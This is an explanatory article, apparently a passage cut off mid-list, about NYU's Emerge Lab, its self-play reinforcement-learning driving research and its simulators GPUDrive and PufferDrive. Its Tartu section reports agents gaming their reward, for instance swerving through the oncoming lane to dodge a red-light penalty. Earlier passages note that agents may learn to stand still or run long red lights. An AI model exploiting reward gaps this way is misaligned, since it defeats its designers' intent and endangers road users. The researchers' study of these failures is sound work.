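# Eugene Vinitsky's Emerge Lab at NYU and its research agenda

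## What is the Emerge Lab, and what is it trying to do?

The Emerge Lab is Eugene Vinitsky's research group at New York University's (NYU) Tandon School of Engineering. It studies what happens when many artificial agents learn at the same time while interacting with each other, and its main test case is simulated traffic. The lab develops algorithms and software, including two open-source driving simulators, GPUDrive and PufferDrive. Most of its work uses reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

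On NYU's robotics site the EMERGE Lab gives its mission as making it "easy and efficient" to develop capable, safe and intelligent multi-agent systems. It lists four current interests:

- scaling up search in multi-agent RL, where search means looking ahead through possible continuations before acting;
- getting meta-reinforcement learning to work, that is, training an agent so that it adapts quickly to situations and partners it has not met;
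- accurate reactive models of human behaviour, meaning simulated people who respond to what a car does;
- an open-source planning stack for a self-driving car, the software that decides where the car goes next.

Vinitsky's NYU Tandon faculty page, *Eugene Vinitsky*, starts with the scientific goal of seeing complex, human-like behaviour emerge when groups of learning agents interact without supervision. That goal leads to four questions. How can RL produce models of human agents? How can researchers make sure that agents designed with RL are human-compatible, so that people can share a road or a task with them? How can they generate environments that challenge and test the agents? What algorithms and software does this work need?

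The two lists overlap most clearly on models of human behaviour. Search and meta-RL are possible answers to the question about algorithms, and the planning stack is a natural place to pursue Vinitsky's stated wish to put controllers designed in simulation into real systems. The lab's list of interests omits generating environments and doesn't name human compatibility, although human compatibility is the purpose of its best-known meta-learning project. In a later profile on NYU Tandon's robotics site, *Eugene Vinitsky*, the last question becomes what is "keeping RL from scaling", which fits the lab's extensive work on fast simulators.

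Agents left to interact without supervision may become very capable and still behave nothing like people. Much of the lab's research addresses this problem.

### People and funding

Vinitsky studied physics at Caltech and UC Santa Barbara, earned a doctorate in control engineering at Berkeley, and then worked as a research scientist in Apple's Special Projects Group, according to C2SMARTER's *Eugene Vinitsky*. His post is in civil and urban engineering, with an affiliation in computer science, which helps explain why a group interested in multi-agent learning works on traffic.

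In September 2025 the EMERGE Lab's team page listed two doctoral students, Daphne Cornelisse and Aditya Makkar; two master's students, Sam Kazemkhani and Aarav Pandya; and an undergraduate, Alex Tang. Cornelisse, first author of several of the lab's driving papers, wants to build agents that are both competent and compatible with people. In a February 2026 essay on the lab's newer site, she argues that current driving benchmarks reward agents for reproducing human mistakes. In her view, agents can be compatible with people without copying everything they do. Makkar studies how intelligent behaviour emerges among several agents, particularly when the environment keeps changing and each agent sees only part of it.

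The lab's papers include co-authors from outside NYU. Joseph Suárez of Puffer.ai co-authored *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from Princeton, Mines Paris and the company Valeo co-authored *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026). Hengyuan Hu of Stanford worked with Vinitsky on the board game Stratego.

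The lab's public funding comes mainly from the US Department of Transportation through C2SMARTER, a consortium of universities that NYU Tandon leads. This funding supported Vinitsky and Cornelisse (2024), *Building Digital Twins via GPU-Accelerated Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, a report on human driver models and GPUDrive. Google DeepMind funds a project on adapting to unfamiliar partners, which Vinitsky runs with the DeepMind scientist Edward Hughes. The Cooperative AI Foundation has partly supported Cornelisse.

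### Two cars at a narrow gap

Two cars approach each other on a street where a parked van leaves room for only one to pass. Each driver wants to get through soon, and both want to avoid a crash.

To train a car for this with RL, a designer must first choose a reward. In their 2026 paper, Cornelisse and colleagues use about the simplest one possible: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. The reward has no term for braking or for whose turn it is, so the agent has to discover that waiting can increase its reward.

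The agent learns a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action. The policy here is a neural network. In the 2025 driving paper by Cornelisse and colleagues, each car observes its own state, its goal, and the road and other vehicles within 50 metres. Ten times per simulated second, the network assigns a probability to each of 91 actions, which combine seven levels of acceleration with thirteen steering angles.

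The lab's standard algorithm for improving such a policy is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO lets the current policy drive for a while, estimates which actions were better or worse than expected, and shifts probability towards the better ones. It also limits the size of each shift to guard against a few lucky episodes overturning everything learned so far. For example, if the car waited at the gap with probability 0.30 and waiting turned out well, the usual clipping range of 20 per cent means that PPO gives no further credit for raising that probability beyond 0.36 in one round of updates.

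In self-play, a copy of the same policy drives the other car. Early in training, both cars behave almost at random and often crash. As one improves, so does the other, so the difficulty rises without anyone designing a curriculum.

In imitation learning, the designer instead records how people behave at many gaps and trains the policy to produce the same actions. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form, treats each recorded moment as a separate example to copy. The lab takes its recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset (WOMD), a public collection of more than 100,000 nine-second traffic scenes with maps and the recorded movements of the road users. Imitation has the advantage of starting from human habits, but small errors compound. A car that drifts slightly from the recorded path soon reaches situations that the recordings hardly cover. Vinitsky and Cornelisse note that such policies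 still crash often when they must respond to other moving agents.

Self-play avoids this weakness, because the agent practises recovering from its own mistakes. Whether it also teaches the agent to play with others it hasn't trained with depends on the kind of game.

### Where self-play is enough

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose self-play reaches an equilibrium, where neither copy of the policy could do better by changing its strategy alone. Even the best possible reply then cannot beat the policy on average, so no other reply can either, whatever the opponent's habits. The designer only has to supply a reward for winning.

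Reaching that point is harder when players hide information from each other. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that keeps shifting towards whatever beats its latest habit goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and never settles on the safe mixture of all three. Stratego has the same problem on a much larger scale. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's flag, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker, which is few enough for methods that reason explicitly about what each player might hold.

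*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Superhuman AI for Stratego using self-play reinforcement learning and test-time search*) describes Ataraxos, a system that solved the problem. Ataraxos learns from scratch. One network places the 40 pieces and another moves them, and both learn from the outcomes of the same games. To keep the system from cycling through strategies, a penalty holds its policy close to random play, and other terms limit how far each update can move it. The penalty and the updates start large and shrink together as training proceeds. The system also discards moves whose estimated effect on the outcome is small, a filter that Vinitsky and others had used earlier to train driving agents. In Stratego, the filter made each round of training about 2.5 times faster and improved the final play.

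Ataraxos also searches before each move. A third network, trained on games played by the finished policy, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from what a player can see. Ataraxos samples possible boards from those predictions, plays each candidate move forward, averages the predicted results, and makes one more damped update that applies only to the current decision. In the match setting, this took about 1.26 seconds a move. Search raised the system's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2095 to 2218. Without the damping, which penalizes straying from the trained move network, search instead lowered the rating to 1733.

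The main test was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom Sokota and colleagues describe as the most decorated player in the game's history. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Niemeijer knew that the system would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for each win or draw. These conditions favoured him, though they also meant that the games were not independent trials. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

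Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, using sixteen H100 graphics processors for a week and four for four days. Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash, DeepMind's earlier Stratego system, cost $3 million to $4.5 million, based partly on a DeepNash author's memory of how long it took. The number of training games is firmer evidence of efficiency because it doesn't depend on hardware prices. DeepNash trained on about 5.5 billion games and Ataraxos on about 160 million. The two systems never played each other because, according to DeepMind's reply, DeepNash's code no longer runs.

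This result is joint work between the Emerge Lab and researchers at other universities. The corresponding authors are Samuel Sokota of Carnegie Mellon and Gabriele Farina of MIT, and the paper credits the original conception to them and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon. Vinitsky contributed to the methods, software and funding, and NYU's computing centre provided the processors. Vinitsky, Sokota, Farina, Kolter and others also wrote a 2025 preprint on RL for games with hidden information, which is on the lab's publication list.

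The general point doesn't depend on Stratego either. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), from a Czech group outside the lab, describes an agent trained to play a real-time strategy game through self-play with a simple win-or-lose reward. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

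Ataraxos also plays oddly. Top players said that it hides its flag in corners that people consider hard to defend, tries bluffs they consider too risky, and stalls when behind in a way that some find rude. None of this hurts its play in Stratego, where being hard to read is an advantage.

### Where it is not

Driving is a mixed-motive setting, in which agents have their own goals but must also coordinate, so being hard to predict is a fault. In the gap example, there are two possible conventions. The car on the van's side waits under convention A, and the car on the clear side waits under convention B. With the simple reward above, and enough time for one car to wait and still arrive, the outcomes are as follows.

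| Who meets whom | What happens | Reward to each car |
|---|---|---|
| A meets A | The car on the van's side waits; both get through | +1 |
| B meets B | The car on the clear side waits; both get through | +1 |
| A on the van's side meets B on the clear side | Both wait until time runs out | 0 |
| A on the clear side meets B on the van's side | Both go, and they collide | −1 |

In self-play between copies of a trained agent, only the first two rows occur. Both outcomes earn the full reward, so accidents of early training can decide which convention the copies adopt. Once they have settled on B, a car that tries A does worse, and further training reinforces B. If local drivers use A, the agent's average reward with them, over both sides of the street, is −0.5, a failure that would not have shown up before the agent first met a person.

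Vinitsky and Cornelisse point out that agents in self-play have no prior reason to prefer the right side of the road to the left. They add that an agent whose neighbours are all copies of itself may drive much closer to them than human comfort and reaction times allow. Cornelisse and colleagues note that a car instructed only to arrive safely could even get there in reverse or sideways.

The problem also arises in fully cooperative games. Ataraxos's techniques also set records in Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score, with an average of 24.65 points out of 25 in the two-player version. But the partners in those games shared the same training, so the scores do not show how well the agent would play with a person. Earlier research on Hanabi found that agents trained through self-play can develop private conventions that fail with human partners.

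The lab is therefore interested in steering self-play towards human conventions, either with recorded driving or by training agents to adapt to their partner. To check the result, the lab uses two substitutes for people. One is human replay, in which the policy drives one car while every other road user repeats its movements from the WOMD recording. At the gap, the oncoming car does what a person once did, which exposes a policy with the wrong convention. But the recorded cars cannot react. If the policy's car stops where the original driver kept going, a recorded car may hit it from behind, so the lab separately counts at-fault collisions, which are those the policy's car caused.

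The other substitute is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula that sets a car's acceleration to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. IDM cars react to the car ahead, slowing when it slows, but they follow a fixed path along the centre of the lane and have no rule for taking turns with other cars. A policy could do well among them and still misjudge who goes first at the van.

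## How do its simulators make large-scale self-play affordable?

PPO discards its experience after each round of updates and collects more with the new policy. If the main reward comes only at the destination, learning to drive well can take billions of steps. Each step moves one agent forward by a tenth of a second, so a billion steps amount to a little over three years of driving. In *PufferDrive 2.0*, the post that introduced the lab's current simulator, Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that PPO already works well at this scale and that the main bottleneck is how fast a simulator can supply experience.

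### Nocturne: driving without pictures

Vinitsky worked on the first simulator in this line, *Nocturne*, while at Meta AI and UC Berkeley, before the lab existed. Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) built it to study how drivers coordinate when each sees only part of the road. Other simulators produced that partial view by drawing a camera image for every driver, which is slow. Nocturne works in two dimensions and calculates directly which objects a driver could see. A driver sees up to 80 metres within a 120-degree cone, can turn its head, and cannot see a car behind another car. The policy receives the positions, speeds and sizes of the visible objects as a list of numbers.

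The scenes come from WOMD. A Waymo car recorded each one while driving through it, so other vehicles disappear from the recording whenever something hides them, and some traffic lights never came into view. Vinitsky and colleagues therefore left out scenes with traffic lights and kept only vehicles present from the start.

Nocturne's headline speed was over 2,000 steps per second, and the detailed measurements in its paper were about 3,400 to 3,800. Each RL training run still took two days on one graphics processor (GPU) and ten ordinary processors (CPUs), and the trained agents crashed often.

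### GPUDrive: hundreds of scenes at once

*GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya et al., 2024; published at ICLR 2025) moved the simulation itself onto the GPU. GPUs are fast when they can do many similar calculations at once, so GPUDrive runs hundreds of separate traffic scenes, or worlds, in parallel. It uses Madrona, an engine that co-author Brennan Shacklett of Stanford and others built for this kind of simulation.

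Traffic is awkward to simulate this way partly because the number of pairs to check for collisions grows much faster than the number of road users. With 30 road users there are 435 pairs, and with 100 there are 4,950. GPUDrive uses a bounding volume hierarchy, a tree of boxes in which each large box encloses several smaller ones. If two large boxes don't overlap, nothing inside one can be touching anything inside the other, so the program skips all those pairs together and does exact checks only on the rest.

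The maps were also too detailed. WOMD marks road edges and lane lines with a point every 0.1 metres, so 50 metres of straight kerb takes about 500 points, though two would be enough. GPUDrive thins the lines with the Visvalingam–Whyatt algorithm, which removes the points that form the smallest triangles with their two neighbours. Points along a straight line go first because their triangles have no area. This leaves 10 to 15 times fewer points, with a small loss of accuracy on curves.

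Finally, GPUDrive saves memory by reserving only what each scene needs. A simulator that reserves the same amount for every scene has to allow for the busiest one, so if one scene has 100 agents and another has five, it reserves space for 200 agents. GPUDrive reserves space for 105. Waymax, an earlier GPU-based driving simulator, ran out of memory beyond 16 parallel worlds when Kazemkhani and colleagues tested it.

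Users can choose among three kinds of observation for the agents. The simplest lists everything within a chosen radius, including objects a driver could not see. The other two use simulated lidar, which sends out beams and records what they hit. The beams can go in all directions, like those of a self-driving car's sensor, or only within a cone that the agent can turn, which approximates human sight. Lidar was about three times faster than the list because the GPU accelerates it, while the list requires scanning nearby objects one by one.

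**How they move.** Agents choose a steering angle and an acceleration. By default, GPUDrive turns these into movement with a bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front and one rear wheel. The car's heading changes at the rate

v × cos β × tan δ / L

where v is speed, δ is the steering angle, L is the car's length, and β is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction its centre moves. At the same speed and steering angle, a vehicle twice as long turns half as fast.

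GPUDrive also offers a simpler model from Waymax, in which

new heading = old heading + s × (vΔt + ½aΔt²)

Here s is the steering command, a is the acceleration and Δt is the length of the step. The bracketed term is the distance covered during the step. This model ignores vehicle length, so a lorry turns like a small car, but researchers can run it backwards to find the commands that would produce a recorded path. This helps imitation learning because WOMD records where cars went but not how their drivers steered, accelerated or braked.

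Each agent's goal is the last recorded position of its vehicle. By default, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. An agent that reaches its goal leaves the scene, because the recording doesn't show where it should go next. Users can add penalties for collisions, but Kazemkhani and colleagues did not use them in their reported experiments.

GPUDrive stores the lines on the road but not which lane a car is in or where that lane leads, so a designer cannot easily reward a car for staying in the middle of its lane. About 2% of goals are unreachable because WOMD labels some openings, such as car-park exits, as solid road edges. Vehicles with those goals replay their recorded movements instead.

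### What "a million steps per second" counts

The title of the GPUDrive paper cites 1 million frames per second, and the measured peak was 2.3 million steps per second. The peak figure includes steps for every car, cyclist and pedestrian, even parked cars that never need to move. In many scenes, between a quarter and three-quarters of the agents start at or very near their goals.

If only agents more than two metres from their goals count, the peak falls to about 200,000 steps per second on randomly chosen scenes, which average about 11 such agents. The figure would be higher for scenes with heavier traffic.

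Both peaks leave out the learning. During training, the computer also has to run the neural network for every agent, store the results and update the policy. The published figures for this full process disagree:

- Kazemkhani and colleagues give 30 million steps an hour on a consumer GPU, which is about 8,300 a second.
- Elsewhere in the same paper they give 200,000 to 500,000 a second, depending on the hardware and on how much of the road each agent observes. This is hard to square with a peak of 200,000 for the simulator alone, unless the scenes were much busier.
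- Cornelisse and colleagues later gave about 30,000 a second in their text and 50,000 in a table.

The last figure is the best for comparing simulators because the table covers all three on the same GPU model and counts only steps from agents that are learning.

Agents train much faster in GPUDrive than in Nocturne. Kazemkhani and colleagues trained agents on the same ten scenes in both simulators, matching the settings as closely as they could. They counted a scene as solved when agents reached 95% of their goals without crashing or leaving the road. Reaching that level took less than three minutes in GPUDrive and about ten hours in Nocturne.

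Training on more scenes also reduced the training time per scene, from about two minutes with 32 scenes to about 15 seconds with 1,024, presumably because much of what a policy learns in one scene helps in the others. Training on the larger set took about 200 minutes in total, although the paper also gives 15 hours for reaching the same goal rate on 1,000 scenes.

### Why the lab rebuilt it

By the time of the PufferDrive comparison, simulating traffic probably took up a small part of GPUDrive's training time, so a faster simulator alone would not have helped much. GPUDrive trained at 50,000 steps per second, or 20 microseconds per step. At its peak speed of 200,000 steps per second, the simulator would account for only 5 of those microseconds. Removing them entirely would raise the training speed to just 67,000 steps per second. This is a rough estimate, since the two speeds come from different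 tests.

Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the slowdown to how GPUDrive arranged data in memory and to the overhead of grouping it into batches. Large maps made the problem worse. Waiting a full day for a result slowed debugging and research, so they worked with Spencer Cheng of Puffer.ai to rebuild the system around PufferLib, an RL library.

The result, PufferDrive, simulates traffic in a compact C program on the CPU and uses the GPU to run and train the network. It also works out in advance which pieces of road lie near each five-metre square of the map, so it doesn't have to search for them at every step. Version 1.0 trained at about 200,000 steps per second. Cornelisse and colleagues released version 2.0 in December 2025 and compared it with its predecessors. The last column here is calculated from the speeds they reported.

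| Simulator | Training steps per second | Time to 80% success | Time for a billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | 2,000 | about 48 hours | 5.8 days |
| GPUDrive | 50,000 | about 1.7 hours | 5.6 hours |
| PufferDrive | 320,000 | about 4 minutes | 52 minutes |

PufferDrive runs 6.4 times as fast as GPUDrive but reaches an 80% success rate, where success means reaching the goal, about 25 times sooner, so speed explains only part of the gain. PufferDrive also needs about a quarter as many steps, roughly 77 million compared with 306 million for GPUDrive, calculated by multiplying speed by time. Cornelisse and colleagues note that the times reflect the efficiency of the learning algorithm as well as the speed of the simulator. The same caution applies to their headline result, a drop in training time on 10,000 WOMD scenes from about 24 hours to about 15 minutes.

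The table may also understate Nocturne's speed. Vinitsky and colleagues reported 3 billion training steps in about two days, or roughly 17,000 a second, on a different GPU. At that rate, a billion steps would take 16 hours, compared with about an hour for PufferDrive, which would make PufferDrive about 18 times as fast instead of 160 times.

### Driving in PufferDrive

According to Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide*, each agent normally receives 1,848 numbers at every step. Seven describe the agent itself and its goal, and the rest describe up to 31 other road users and 232 pieces of road, using seven numbers for each. PufferDrive offers 91 combinations of steering and acceleration, as well as a set of 12 actions that makes movement more realistic by controlling how quickly acceleration changes.

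The default reward is the one from the gap example plus a very small penalty for abrupt changes of speed. An agent reaches a goal when it comes within two metres of it at or below a set speed. It then returns to its starting point and drives again without the other agents, which produces more experience from the same scene. The main score excludes any mistakes made after the first goal.

Agents can instead receive a new goal each time they reach one and keep driving. Emerge Lab recommends this for the larger maps from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In its *PufferDrive* documentation, the lab suggests training on two CARLA towns for 2 to 3 billion steps, which would take about two to three hours at 300,000 steps per second.

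PufferDrive 2.0 doesn't support overpasses or traffic lights. Cornelisse and colleagues planned both for PufferDrive 3.0, along with rewards for obeying traffic law and agents with more varied priorities. Version 3.0 does not seem to have come out. The simulator guide still described version 2.0 in June 2026, and *CounterPlay*, a September 2026 paper on self-play driving, cites version 2.0.0.

### What the lab has released

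The lab shares most of what another group would need to repeat or extend its work:

- **Code.** All three simulators are on GitHub. Nocturne and GPUDrive carry the MIT licence, which allows commercial use.
- **Trained agents.** PufferDrive comes with one policy trained on WOMD and another trained on two CARLA towns. Cornelisse's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has three more from early 2025.
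- **Processed data.** Users can download 10,000 training scenes and 10,000 validation scenes from WOMD in PufferDrive's format, as well as CARLA maps. There is also a small set for GPUDrive from nuPlan, another driving dataset, which Emerge Lab's *GPUDrive-NuPlan-MiniSet* page marks as MIT-licensed.
- **Benchmarks.** One is the human replay test. The other is a faster version of Waymo's Sim Agents Challenge, which compares the statistics of simulated and recorded driving. It can evaluate 100 scenes in under a minute, but it gives each agent its destination, while the original challenge also requires the agent to infer where the driver was heading.
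- **Browser tools.** Visitors can drive alongside trained agents in a demo, or edit the roads and movements in a WOMD scene.

The MIT licence covers the code but not Waymo's data. Waymo (2025) allows only non-commercial use, and its terms apply to any model trained on the data. Researchers may share such a model if they pass on the same restrictions. They may share copies of the data, including modified ones, only with people who have registered with Waymo and accepted its terms. In 2022, Vinitsky and colleagues withheld Nocturne's trained agents because of Waymo's restrictions.

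The appendices of the Nocturne and GPUDrive papers list the dataset under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. This appears to be a mistake, because the GPUDrive paper's main text calls the licence non-commercial and Waymo's *FAQ* warns people not to consider it open source.

The terms matter because the lab wants to build software for a real self-driving car, and they forbid anyone from using a model trained on WOMD to operate a vehicle, even a temporary prototype on a test track. The lab would need a separate licence from Waymo or a policy trained on other data. It could use CARLA's maps or map the streets where the car will drive, as Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) did in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* when they used PufferDrive to train agents for the Estonian city of Tartu.

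### Pictura adds a driver's view

PufferDrive's list of nearby vehicles can include a car hidden behind a lorry, so a policy trained on that list may learn to react to things that no camera could show it. *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by extending PufferDrive so that agents learn from simulated camera images. The work comes from the French company Valeo, but it is not entirely independent of the lab's project because one of its authors, Valentin Charraut, also co-authored PufferDrive.

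Yin and colleagues call PufferDrive the best public starting point they know of for this kind of research. They kept its C simulator and PPO training program but added much of what the driving task needed, including traffic lights, parked cars, walls that block the view, and goals placed along lanes. Many of these changes follow Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system that Vinitsky co-authored.

Pictura draws the world as plain coloured shapes, without textures or lighting. Each agent has four cameras, and each image is 96 by 54 pixels. The renderer can produce views for up to 500,000 agent steps per second on one H100 GPU. As with GPUDrive, training is much slower. It reached about 1.3 million steps per second across 32 H100s, or about 40,000 per GPU. At the combined rate, the longest training run, of 50 billion steps, would take about 11 hours. At the 2,000 steps per second listed for Nocturne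 in the table, it would take more than nine months.

The policy from that run, Alberti, drives almost as well on the CARLA maps as one trained on exact positions, except that it runs more red lights, which cover only a few pixels in its images. On road layouts from WOMD, which neither policy had trained on, Alberti reached 86% of its goals and the other policy reached 72%. In these tests, the policy also controlled the other road users, so the results don't show how it would drive among people.

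Yin and colleagues also tested whether the policies relied on hidden information. They removed one nearby road user at a time from a scene and measured how much each policy's probability of braking changed. Removing a fully hidden road user made no difference to Alberti, but it did affect the policy with exact information. In a separate test at blind corners, Alberti slowed down whether or not a car was coming, while the other policy sped up when the hidden road was empty.

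## How well do agents drive when they learn only from each other?

Self-taught agents nearly always reach their destinations without crashing when they drive among copies of themselves. They do much worse among other kinds of drivers, and they tend not to learn traffic rules that aren't part of their reward.

### Ten thousand unseen scenes

In the lab's 2025 driving paper, Cornelisse and colleagues set out to make simulated road users reliable enough for testing self-driving cars. If simulated drivers crash in one test out of ten, engineers have to work out whether each crash reveals a fault in the car or the simulation.

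Each agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 whenever it hit another vehicle or left the road. Agents kept driving after a crash, so penalties could add up. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that an agent may learn to stand still, because when it acts at random it crashes far more often than it reaches its goal. The remedy is to keep its actions random enough early in training that it sometimes reaches a goal by accident.

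The network had only about 50,000 parameters and no memory of earlier moments. It trained in GPUDrive for 24 hours on one A100 GPU, controlling up to 64 vehicles in each scene.

In 10,000 WOMD scenes that the policy had not trained on, an average of 99.81% of agents reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Without the many cars that started almost at their goals, those figures were 99.4%, 0.5% and 0.6%.

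Small error rates also add up across a scene. In 896 of the 10,000 scenes, at least one car crashed, left the road or missed its goal, which Cornelisse and colleagues consider too many for fully automated testing. They estimate one crash about every 30 minutes, which matches a 0.5% chance of collision in nine seconds. They cite one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco, which would be about 620 hours of driving at 40 km/h.

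Cars left the road most often at unusual layouts such as roundabouts, tight corners and car parks, and large vehicles had the most trouble. Collisions were most common at junctions, on fast highways and in crowded areas, where one driver often has to let another go first. Distant goals made both problems worse because the nine-second limit pushed agents to squeeze through.

The number of training scenes mattered up to a point. Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 WOMD scenes. With 10,000 or more, they found no significant difference between performance on training scenes and on new ones, so the policies had learned something general about driving in these scenes instead of memorizing particular ones.

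The agent had not learned to turn round. Fewer than 2% of the cars in the recordings make a U-turn or drive in reverse, and most of those reversing are leaving a parking space. When the researchers moved the goals behind the cars in 13 scenes, the share of goals reached fell from 100% to 53.5%. Fifteen minutes of extra training on those scenes brought it back to 100%. Agents can evidently learn a missing manoeuvre quickly, but testing them on the training scenes doesn't show whether they could turn round elsewhere.

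### Why the comparison with imitation is imperfect

Cornelisse and colleagues compare their agents with BehaviorGPT and VBD, two leading imitation models from the 2024 Waymo Sim Agents Challenge. Those models collide in 5–6% of scenes and leave the road in 6–12%. The researchers report an improvement of 15 times or more, which is about right for both kinds of failure combined. For collisions alone, the improvement is 11 to 14 times, based on the published figures.

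However, the two groups of agents had different tasks. The lab's agents are given their destinations, while models in the challenge have to infer them, and the lab's agents aren't scored on how closely they resemble the recorded drivers. The challenge also includes pedestrians and cyclists, but the lab left them out, along with traffic lights.

The two collision rates may also be in different units. The paper describes the imitation models' rate as a share of scenes, but its own headline rate is the average share of cars that collide in each scene. The lab's agents failed in some way in about 9% of scenes, though that figure includes missed goals. The comparison supports self-play as a way to get low crash rates when the designer can state the task, but it is little evidence of which method produces the better model of a human driver.

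### Gigaflow: a thousand times more practice

Apple researchers took self-play much further in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), published the same month. Vinitsky is one of the paper's seven equal first contributors and is listed under Apple. The paper describes Gigaflow, a simulator and training system whose agents drove 1.6 billion km in under ten days on eight GPUs. That took a trillion steps, compared with 1 to 2 billion in the lab's study. The trained networks have 6 million parameters in total.

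Gigaflow's agents all share one policy, but they drive differently because each gets its own random set of reward weights at the start of an episode. One may be penalised heavily for collisions and lightly for discomfort, while another may be penalised little for running red lights. In this technique, called reward conditioning, the policy receives the weights of the agent it is driving but not those of other agents, so it must learn to drive among agents whose priorities it doesn't know. After training, a user can choose a driving style by setting the weights.

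Without further training, one policy beat the best earlier systems on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Best earlier score | Gigaflow | Traffic around the tested car |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, average of three route sets | 88.3 | 94.7 | Rule-based cars and scripted hazards |
| nuPlan | 92.2 | 93.8 | IDM cars following lane centres |
| Waymax | 94.3 | 99.2 | IDM cars following recorded paths |

Waymax has no overall score, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised one that combines progress with the share of scenes free of collisions and off-road driving. They reviewed all 187 of the policy's collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes and judged that the policy could have avoided five of them.

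In the tests on recorded scenes, the recordings supplied the starting positions and, in Waymax, the paths, but a formula controlled the other cars' speed, as the table shows. The abstract describes these tests as taking place "amidst human drivers". The results are good evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar maps and rule-based traffic, but weaker evidence that it can handle human drivers.

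The paper's most striking result, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from an easier test. Every car used the same policy, with its weights set for cautious driving. The researchers removed the random disturbances used in training, restored normal traffic lights, let the agents make decisions more often, and made each car see the others as 10 cm larger on every side. An agent drove about 3 million km on average before it hit something or left the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention the US average of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for reference, but that figure comes from roads where people drive differently from one another and aren't all cautious.

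Gigaflow uses no human driving data, but it relies on human design. Its reward has nine terms, including ones for lane position, comfort, reversing and red lights, though Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call it minimalistic. They kept red lights to ten seconds or less because PPO values later rewards less than earlier ones, so an agent facing a long wait might gain by driving through. They also designed up to 5% of agents to be occasionally blind to other vehicles and up to 10% to brake at random. They used an automated search to tune some of the training and simulator settings.

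Later projects address some of Gigaflow's limits. *TerraZero* (2026) points out that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps and made all agents move in the same way. *SHRED* (2026) trains cars, cyclists and pedestrians together but gives each type its own way of moving, rewards and goals. Gigaflow also worked entirely in simulation, where agents received object positions directly. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends self-play to camera images and reports that the learned driving carries over to real-world observations after light adaptation of the perception system.

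### What happened in Tartu

Gigaflow's code is not public, so other groups have to rebuild the approach. Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu did so in PufferDrive, using randomized rewards modelled on Gigaflow's and a map of their city containing 436 km of lanes. They trained PufferDrive's standard network and a Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, for eight to ten days each on one GPU.

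On CARLA's main test routes, the standard network scored 30 and the Transformer 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. On the other two sets of routes, the two networks scored between 17 and 27, while Gigaflow scored 99 and 92.

The Transformer lost most of its points for breaking rules. It hit vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, so crashes with other road users don't explain the gap. It completed 84% of the main routes. The standard network also lost points by leaving routes or getting stuck, and it completed only 56%.

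Some cars get stuck in a situation like the van's in the narrow street. A car pulls out to pass the vehicle ahead, meets another coming towards it, and both brake. Neither moves again because CARLA's car doesn't give way and the trained policy doesn't back off.

Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the Transformer's red-light violations and estimate that about 84% came from a difference between what their training and CARLA count as a violation. Their training penalized a car for touching the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also penalizes a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red.

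In the other 16%, the agent exploited a gap in the reward. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the agent swerved around the line through the oncoming lane and avoided the penalty.

The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs, so the researchers didn't reward stopping. Of 117 stop-sign violations in CARLA, 62% happened when the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, the car yielded but stopped in the wrong place, and in the remaining 14% it drove on and created danger.

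To test whether the Transformer used stop lines, the researchers built 63 scenes in which a car on a side road and a car on the main road would collide if neither slowed. None of the cars collided, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of the scenes, even though it had priority. Hiding the stop lines changed who yielded in only one scene, so the agents had learned to avoid each other without learning what the lines meant.

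Other habits emerged without a specific reward. The Transformer turned from the correct lane in 127 of 128 scenes. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71%, and drove across in front in 15%. It stopped for waiting pedestrians in 39% of scenes.

#### How much do the Tartu explanations explain?

Sisask and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap with Gigaflow, and none is sufficient alone.

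- **Smaller models.** Their networks had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth of Gigaflow's. But in their preliminary experiments, size made little difference. The amount of practice may matter more. The standard network gained 630 years of driving experience and the Transformer 57, while Gigaflow gained 9,500.
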